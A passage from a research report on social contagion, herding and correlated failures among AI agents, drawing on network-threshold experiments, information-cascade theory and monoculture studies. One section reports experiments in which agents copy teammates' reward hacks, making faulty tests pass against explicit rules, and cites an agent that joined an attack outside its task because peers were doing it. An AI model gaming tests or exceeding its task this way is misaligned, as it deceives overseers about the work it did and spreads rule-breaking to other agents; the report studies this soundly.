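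Baumann and Starnini write the response as f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k from 1 to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

The number of contacts that had to share a post before an agent was likely to share it rose with the agent's total number of contacts, but much more slowly than that total. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. Agents also responded differently to the same proportion of contacts. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

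The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time if it was the gun post and at most 23 per cent of the time if it was any of the others. The probability of sharing usually rose gradually with the number of contacts who had shared the post, so these agents had soft thresholds.

Baumann and Starnini then ran cascades among 1,000 such agents. Each time more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent decided again, with no memory of having declined before. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

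1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If f were the same at every step, this would be the contagion formula from the previous section. But if an agent says yes with probability 0.1 at the first exposure and, if it hasn't already, 0.5 at the second, the probability that it has said yes after both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, with the first exposure adding 10 percentage points and the second adding 45.

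### The seed needed to reach half the network

The experiment used three kinds of network. Two were random, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155. The tipping point in the table is the share of agents that had to start with the post for it to reach half the network. Baumann and Starnini calculated these values from the measured responses.

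| Post | Random, 2 contacts on average | Random, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | not reached with seeds up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The gun post spread much as Watts's theory predicts. In the sparse network, one sharing contact was often enough to make an agent share it, and the reproduction number among agents that one contact could tip was 0.79. This is just too low for a single sharer to start a large cascade, but with a seed of 1.6 per cent the post's reach jumped to about 73 per cent of the network. When agents had five contacts on average, each sharer had less influence and the post needed a larger seed. For the other posts, the reproduction number in the sparse network was between 0.03 and 0.33. Agents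 usually shared these posts only after several of their contacts had, which happens more easily when agents have more contacts.

All four posts needed a smaller seed in the network with hubs than in the random network with five contacts. Watts had found that cascades are harder to start in uneven networks. The results may differ because his concerned very small seeds, and because his hubs needed the same share of active contacts as everyone else, while the hubs here needed a smaller share.

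When Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations, with the language model making every decision, the results closely matched the calculations, although the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted. They expected this match because each agent saw only the post and the two numbers, and f gives the model's exact response to those.

The more informative test left out the agent's degree. Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves for all the degrees that occurred in a network and gave every agent the average. In the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts made up only 11 per cent of the population but had 94 per cent of the weight in this average, so the calculation predicted that a seed of 1 per cent or less would be enough for any of the posts. The true figures were 4 to 13 per cent. The predicted cascade size was wrong by an average of 15 to 36 percentage points across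 the seed sizes tested.

Few people would use a plain average, because it gives a rare hub the same weight as hundreds of ordinary agents. Weighting each degree by how often a cascade reaches agents with that degree reduced the average error across all posts and networks from 14 to about 8 percentage points, but some error remained in all twelve combinations of post and network.

The direction of the error also varied. In the sparse network, the plain average gave a 45 per cent chance of sharing the gun post when one of three contacts had shared it, instead of 82 per cent. As a result, it failed to predict a large cascade. No single correction can therefore fix the predictions. The section "How to measure one agent's effect on the whole" discusses the consequences for testing.

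The study covers one small model, one prompt and four posts. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist with different wording, and the instruction to maximise engagement may have made the agents more willing to follow others. Agents could only answer yes or no, so they could not share a post with a correction attached. Agents with memory might become harder to persuade after declining once, or give in after being asked repeatedly, and the formula would then no longer hold.

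### Clusters and lasting agreement among AI agents

That experiment could not test Centola and Macy's argument about long links because its networks had few clusters (groups whose members are also each other's contacts). In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested the argument with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. They told agents how many of ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, rising little with the first few peers and then steeply. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was three peers if they were experts but more than nine if they were unreliable.

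The agent's instructions mattered even more. Agents described as credulous accepted a claim from a single peer, and those described as sceptical never accepted it. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore give the same model almost any threshold.

In networks of 30 agents with equal numbers of links, the forecast reached an average of 67 per cent of agents when the links were clustered and 43 per cent when they were mostly random. This supports Centola and Macy, although the networks were small and Banerjee and Moghaddas chose conditions in which cascades were close to failing. They found the same tendency, but weaker, with a second model, Mistral-7B.

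They also added agents that never gave up the belief and increased their number until everyone agreed. The agreement remained after they removed these agents. The effect was strongest for implausible forecasts, which needed the most pressure to establish, but once their contacts agreed, agents held on to them almost as firmly as to plausible ones. Correcting the agent that started such a cascade would then come too late. However, the simulated agents never learned the next day's actual temperature, and such outside evidence might have broken the agreement.

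## Imitation, when agents take others' choices as evidence

Two papers published in 1992 showed that a buyer who orders bearings early because a rival has done so may be making the best use of what she knows, even if her own supplier says that everything is on schedule. They also showed that a population of equally sensible buyers can settle on the wrong choice.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who arrive one by one to choose between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first must have heard, sees that it cancels out her own tip, and goes by the odds, which favour A. She would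 have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

### How sensible choices lead to a wrong one

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently found the same effect and named it an informational cascade. A cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own information.

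In this argument, each agent has a private signal, which is evidence that only it can see and that may be wrong. The agents choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. They only want to be right and gain nothing from matching one another.

Suppose buyers decide in turn whether to order bearings early. At the start, a shortage and normal supply are equally likely. Each buyer has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, and a buyer whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. Supply is in fact normal, so the right choice is to wait.

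The first buyer follows her hint, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he flips a coin.

Suppose the third buyer sees two early orders. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595 if a shortage is coming, and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195 if supply is normal. She therefore puts the chance of a shortage at 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 per cent. A hint that supply is normal lowers this only to 57 per cent, so she orders early whatever her hint is. Her order therefore reveals nothing about her hint, and every later buyer faces the same calculation.

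| First two buyers | Probability when waiting is right | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 59.5% | Everyone waits |
| Both order early | 19.5% | Everyone orders early |
| One of each | 21% | The choices cancel out and the third buyer starts afresh |

The population locks onto the wrong choice with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 per cent. If the hints have accuracy p, the general formula is

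P(wrong) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which gives 37 per cent for hints that are right 60 per cent of the time and 6 per cent for hints that are right 90 per cent of the time. The lock-in also comes quickly. The chance that ten buyers have still not started a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,500.

A buyer who ignored everyone else would be right 70 per cent of the time, while late buyers, who have watched the whole market, are right 75 per cent. If 100 buyers had pooled their hints and followed the majority, they would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but almost none of the information in those hints reaches the later buyers.

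The model also explains where one kind of threshold comes from. A buyer whose hint favors waiting will order early once early orders outnumber decisions to wait by two. Her threshold is the lead of one choice over the other, whereas the thresholds in the previous section were a number or a share of contacts.

A small amount of public information can break a herd, because everyone knows that the herd is based on little information. Suppose a trade association announces that supply is normal, and the announcement is as reliable as one private hint. The estimated chance of a shortage falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The next buyer whose own hint also points to normal supply lowers the estimate to 36 per cent and waits. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when signals are 75 per cent accurate, an average of ten such announcements per 1,000 agents raises the chance of ending in the right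 cascade from 81 to 98 per cent.

Agents are harder to sway when they forget that others were copying too. A buyer who treats ten early orders in a row as independent hints will put the chance of a shortage at 99.98 per cent, when the evidence supports only 75. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call this mistake correlation neglect in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of research. In some of the models they review, agents who make it grow more and more certain of a wrong answer. The review also cites a study in which patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the transplant queue had refused them.

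Who chooses first affects how often the population is right. If the first buyer's hints are right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, the second buyer always copies her choice, and so does everyone after him. The population is then right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75, because every choice depends on her hint alone. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. This order limits the influence of senior judges on the rest, as the 2021 review notes.

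### When agents can see reasons or results

If every buyer could see all the earlier hints, later buyers would almost certainly make the right choice. But Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their review that wrong cascades can still form and last forever when each buyer sees only the previous buyer's hint as well as their own. Although the extra hint makes each choice a little more accurate, the earlier choices soon outweigh both hints.

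If the size of a buyer's order rises smoothly with her confidence, the next buyer can infer her hint from it, and no cascade forms. But adding just one intermediate option can make things worse. Suppose a buyer loses nothing if her choice is correct, 1 if it is wrong, and 0.25 in either case if she places an order of half the usual size. If her hint is right 70 per cent of the time, following it loses her 0.3 on average, so she does better with the half order. The first buyer therefore places a half order whatever her hint is. Her order reveals nothing about her hint, so everyone after her does the same.

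Agents that can talk could state their reasons. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of whether they do this well enough, using a hidden profile task. Groups of four AI agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts the agents had in common favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents held showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

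Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other Claude models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. People in groups often fail to mention facts that only they know, or mention them but give way once the others agree. The scores alone do not show which of these the agents did.

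Anthropic points out that making agents trust one another more would help with the hidden profile but worsen the problem of false reports. In a second test, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62 per cent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5.

Feedback on results can end a wrong cascade, but agents receive it only for options that somebody tries. In an example from the 2021 review, option A either earns or loses 1, option B either earns or loses 2, and everyone sees the result of each choice. Suppose the first agent tries A and earns 1. If the next agent has a hint that gives B a 70 per cent chance of being good, it expects to earn 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 from B. That is less than the 1 from A, so it chooses A. The agent after that reasons the same way, and nobody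 finds out whether B would have earned 2.

Results that vary by chance are even weaker evidence, and agents may still settle on the worse option after trying both several times. The review also cites a model of online ratings in which more accurate customer reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because buyers stop using their own information sooner.

### The Music Lab with AI agents

These models assume that agents weigh evidence perfectly. *Steering the Herd* (2025) tested how language models update their beliefs when they receive an explicit private signal. The language models reacted too strongly to signals that contradicted their current belief and too weakly to signals that supported it. Studies of people have found the same biases. Because of these biases, the language models needed stronger evidence from others before they ignored their own signal, so by this measure AI agents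 herd less readily than the theory predicts. In most real tasks, however, agents are not told how reliable their own judgement is.

The best-known experiment on herding among people, which had no such labels, was the Music Lab, an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download them. The researchers divided the participants into nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, people saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they did not. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable where people saw download counts, especially in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity.

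*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 in which agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these 16 worlds listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

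Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in each world departed from the same model's independent choices. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the world with counts, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all songs. D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds. If two songs split recommendations evenly in the independent world, then D, using natural logarithms, is 0.02 when they split 60 to 40 in the world with counts and 0.37 when they split 90 to 10.

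All 13 models departed from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did in the human experiment under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. Models that answer directly diverged more than those that reason step by step first, by a factor of 2.4 under weak influence and 3.2 under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

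Worlds with the same model and songs also ended up with different winners. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds. This is a large gap, since the average share with 48 songs is only 2.1 per cent. When the researchers split an independent world into random halves, the halves differed by 0.3 points. The models without step-by-step reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but none was under weak influence.

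The next table gives the correlations between the songs' popularity and their independent appeal, and between later agents' choices and those of the first 30.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
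| Other models (average of 8) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.998 |

Later agents may closely match the first 30 because they like the same songs, rather than because they copied them. Shared taste probably explains much of the match in GPT-5, where popularity also stayed close to independent appeal (0.89 under weak influence). It cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where the first 30 agents determined the ranking almost completely and the ranking had little to do with the songs the model would have recommended without the counts.

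Among people, later choices tended to correct the early ones. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second half of each world and found that people's choices moved closer to independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, the correlation between choices and independent appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among AI agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. This lack of correction matters most for the models whose choices had moved furthest from their independent ones, since the others had less to correct. Correction might have begun after more than 720 agents had chosen.

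More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that every more capable model diverged less. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others averaged 11, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. The best models available in late 2026 are more capable than any of the 13, and if the trend holds, they will herd less on a task like this one.

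*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite tendency among agents that assessed applications one after another. Large models, with at least 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost no errors. The paper attributes this to later agents adopting the first one's decision. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because agents running the same model might agree anyway. Agents in the Music Lab study saw only counts, whereas these agents passed on written reasons, and the paper argues that more capable models write more authoritative ones. When one agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the next agents rejected 23 per cent more applications than when it described the same data neutrally.

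The comparison with people in the Music Lab is rough. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while the AI agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample any number of songs, but the agents had to pick exactly four. When agents could pick 12, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of the herding therefore came from the limit, because a song that nobody picks cannot gain a recommendation.

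However, people favoured songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, and most models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to list order, in which case the gap between people and AI agents is larger than it appears. Only a human experiment with the same lyrics and rules could measure that gap. All the agents in each world ran on the same model, so the results may not apply to a mixed population.

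### Copying a cheat that the rules forbid

Taste in music has no right answer, and recommending a popular song breaks no rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents also copy choices that their instructions forbid. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the predictions and analysis in advance. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

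Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code for the test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task within the rules was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. In most experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

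Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated, but in teams 33 per cent did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that any code counts as accepted once it passes the tests they can see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this line, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

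Seeing a teammate's cheat had a larger effect. In the live teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats planted in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
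| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat made most of the difference. In Banerjee and Moghaddas' weather experiment, by contrast, one peer was usually not enough.

An agent might copy a cheat because it takes the cheat as evidence of what the system permits, or simply of what works. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 96 per cent copied it. 68 per cent still did when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

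The labels clearly matter, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But permission explains only part of the copying, since agents also copied code marked as forbidden in the record. In another test, Vaid presented the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the version presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the version presented as their own. Most of the effect therefore depended on having a working solution available, not on anyone else having cheated.

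This also makes the spread different from an informational cascade. The agents saw the full code, so they had no hidden signal to infer from a teammate's choice. In theory, visible reasons protect against wrong cascades, but here they gave the agents a method to copy. The agents also knew the rule, and that did not stop them. One of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face likewise noted that the attack was outside its task but carried on, partly because of "peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

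Honest teammates could slow the copying if they spoke up in time. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the record itself, instead of in the chat, made almost no difference.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, even when the record for that problem was empty. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so most of the increase depended on what was still in the conversation.

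Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model and in two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12 per cent.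 Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The planted cheater didn't cause all of this cheating. The 11 per cent who cheated early is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheaters had not seen its code. Some may have cheated because they saw honest solutions fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14 per cent. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may therefore overstate the effect of a cheating neighbour.

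Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in networks with random links and 26 per cent in clustered ones. Contagion would produce this difference if one exposure were often enough to make an agent cheat, but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference was real. On the second problem, which also had the planted cheater, no other agent cheated in any round.

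## Correlated behaviour, when agents act alike without influencing each other

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, most of the agents that cheated in the first round after the planted cheat had never seen it. They ran on the same model and faced the same faulty test, which may be enough to explain why they did the same thing. Cascades and common causes both produce correlated failures, meaning that agents fail together more often than they would if each failed independently.

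Correlated behaviour can look identical to a decision spreading from agent to agent. Suppose a thousand purchasing agents run on the same model and all misread "04/03" in a message, but check their mail at different times. A few wrong entries appear early in the morning, the number climbs steeply as more agents reach the message, and it levels off once nearly all have read it. A rumour that passes from agent to agent produces the same S-shaped curve.

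### How correlation widens the range of outcomes

Suppose each of N agents fails at a task with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and if any two agents have correlation r, each pair has covariance rp(1 − p). The share of agents that fail is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by N. Its variance is therefore the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

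[Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p)] / N² = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

The average share of agents that fail is p, whatever the correlation r. Correlation changes only how the failures bunch together. The table gives the standard deviation of that share, in percentage points, when each agent fails 5 per cent of the time.

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
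| 0.01 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

Adding agents shrinks only the term (1 − r)/N, so at r = 0.2 it soon stops helping. The average of a thousand such agents varies about as much as the average of five independent ones. If each agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing, even a correlation of 0.2 raises that chance to 24 per cent when another given agent is known to have failed.

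Two populations can have the same failure rate (p = 5 per cent) and the same correlation between agents' failures (r = 0.2) and still fail in very different ways. In the first, all the agents act as a single agent on a fifth of tasks and independently on the rest, so they all fail together on 1 per cent of tasks. In the second, 21 per cent of tasks are hard. Each agent independently fails a hard task with probability 24 per cent, and no agent fails an easy one, so a thousand of these agents practically never all fail at once.

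Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong 5.2 per cent of the time, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Anyone who relies on several models to catch one another's mistakes should still count joint failures directly.

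### The same choices, grouped differently

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) changed the correlation between agents while leaving their individual behaviour almost unchanged. Groups of nine agents had one last chance to get their jobs processed. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. The agents all read a record showing that A was working again after a failure, then chose a server simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices.

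Each prompt also contained a number with no stated purpose. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each agent received a different one. Both conditions used the same prompts equally often, so only the grouping differed.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose A at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. With different numbers, the groups completed an average of 7.25 of the eight possible jobs. With a common number, they completed 5.12, because 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. By the variance formula, this split corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 within a group. The gap was similar for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose groups completed 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.50 with a common number.

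### How alike copies of one model act

Copies of a model can make the same choice even when they have an enormous range of options. Anthropic reported several cases in August 2026. When 30 agents running on one model came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time and ruined their own scores.

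The branch name and the story title are the best evidence that agents can act alike without influencing each other. Agents that start at the same moment have little to copy, and the title recurred in separate runs. The players in the prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, so influence may explain part of their shared strategy.

Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. That is plausible, but these observations include no comparison with people.

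### When everyone uses the same algorithm

One danger of a monoculture is that a single flaw affects everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can also make decisions worse when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, independently of the other, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

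Suppose two firms take turns to hire one candidate each from a pool of three, and only the best candidate is of any use. A firm's own ranking puts her first 57.1 per cent of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms does so 60.5 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan study, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But one of them hires the best candidate 87.7 per cent of the time if both use the algorithm, compared with 88.4 per cent if both do their own ranking. This is because both firms miss her when the algorithm ranks her last, whereas with separate rankings the second firm may choose her after the first has overlooked her.

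The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

Critics also argue that an applicant whom the common algorithm rates poorly has no chance anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. They accept that several algorithms together can hold more information than one. However, a single algorithm that combined them all could do at least as well. It is unclear whether firms could build one in practice. The argument about jobs does not extend to errors such as the misread date, because the number of agents that can be wrong at once is not fixed.

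### Whether different models fail independently

Using models from several companies breaks up a monoculture only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

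Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but these come from another study, so the comparison is rough. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome also pushes all the errors in the same direction.

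A fair baseline is even harder to find for open-ended answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, scored the similarity of different models' answers to the same prompt and found averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt resemble each other. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study gave the same prompts to people.

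Some models do make different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored deviations on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a measure of correlated failure was 0.167 for the least diverse fifth of model pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse fifth. Whether two models come from the same provider is a weaker predictor of shared errors. On one mix of tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones.

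### Why records confuse influence with similarity

Joey jumps off a bridge, and then his friend Ian jumps too. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list several possible reasons. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, the two may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

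Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form links. Environmental confounding, a term used in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), is the effect of shared surroundings. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if researchers cannot observe the traits behind both the links and the behaviour, they need strong further assumptions to separate influence from homophily using records of who did what and when.

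Suppose half of a group of purchasing agents run on a model that misreads a date in 30 per cent of weeks, and half on a model that does so in 2 per cent. Agents have links only to others on the same model, and none influences another. An agent whose contact misread a date last week has a 28 per cent chance of misreading one this week, compared with 14 per cent if the contact read it correctly. The chance is higher because the contact's error makes it more likely that both agents use the less accurate model. The contact's error came first, but that is not evidence that it influenced the agent.

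Shared surroundings also make influence hard to measure. Shalizi and Thomas cite the economist Charles Manski, who showed in 1993 that researchers generally cannot determine from data how strongly a group's average behaviour influences its members unless they make strong assumptions about how the influence works.

Spiro faced this problem when testing whether language models had influenced human forecasters. After ChatGPT's release, human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved closer to the models' forecasts. But both had moved towards the true outcomes, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no significant effect of the models, though the test was too weak to rule out a small one.

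One solution is to observe the traits and compare only agents that share them. Among purchasing agents on the error-prone model, the chance of a misreading is 30 per cent whatever the contact did, so the apparent influence disappears. With people, researchers would have to know every trait that matters. An AI agent's model and instructions are usually on record, though outsiders can rarely see them. Another solution is to compare linked agents with equally similar agents that have no link. If the linked agents still resemble each other more, the extra resemblance suggests influence, unless they also share more of their surroundings. Researchers can also give isolated copies of the agents the same input, since any failures the copies share must have a common cause.

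Tracking the same agents over time also helps show whether they influenced one another. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that posts became significantly more alike over 18 weeks in 12 of the 42 Moltbook forums it examined. Long-standing members did not become significantly more alike in any of the converging forums it could test, which is evidence against agents having adopted one another's style. Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) likewise found that AI agents on another social platform already resembled other agents when they began following them.

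### When similar agents share a tipping point

A common cause can start a cascade. Suppose a rush of orders begins whenever more than 10 per cent of 1,000 buyers misread a date. If each buyer independently misreads 5 per cent of dates, a rush practically never begins. In the two correlated populations described earlier, a rush begins for 1 per cent and 21 per cent of dates, respectively.

The higher figure belongs to the population whose members almost never all fail together. It often has moderate failures, which are enough to pass this tipping point. If the tipping point were 30 per cent, only the population whose members sometimes all fail together would ever reach it. The average failure rate and the correlation are therefore not enough to determine the risk of a cascade.

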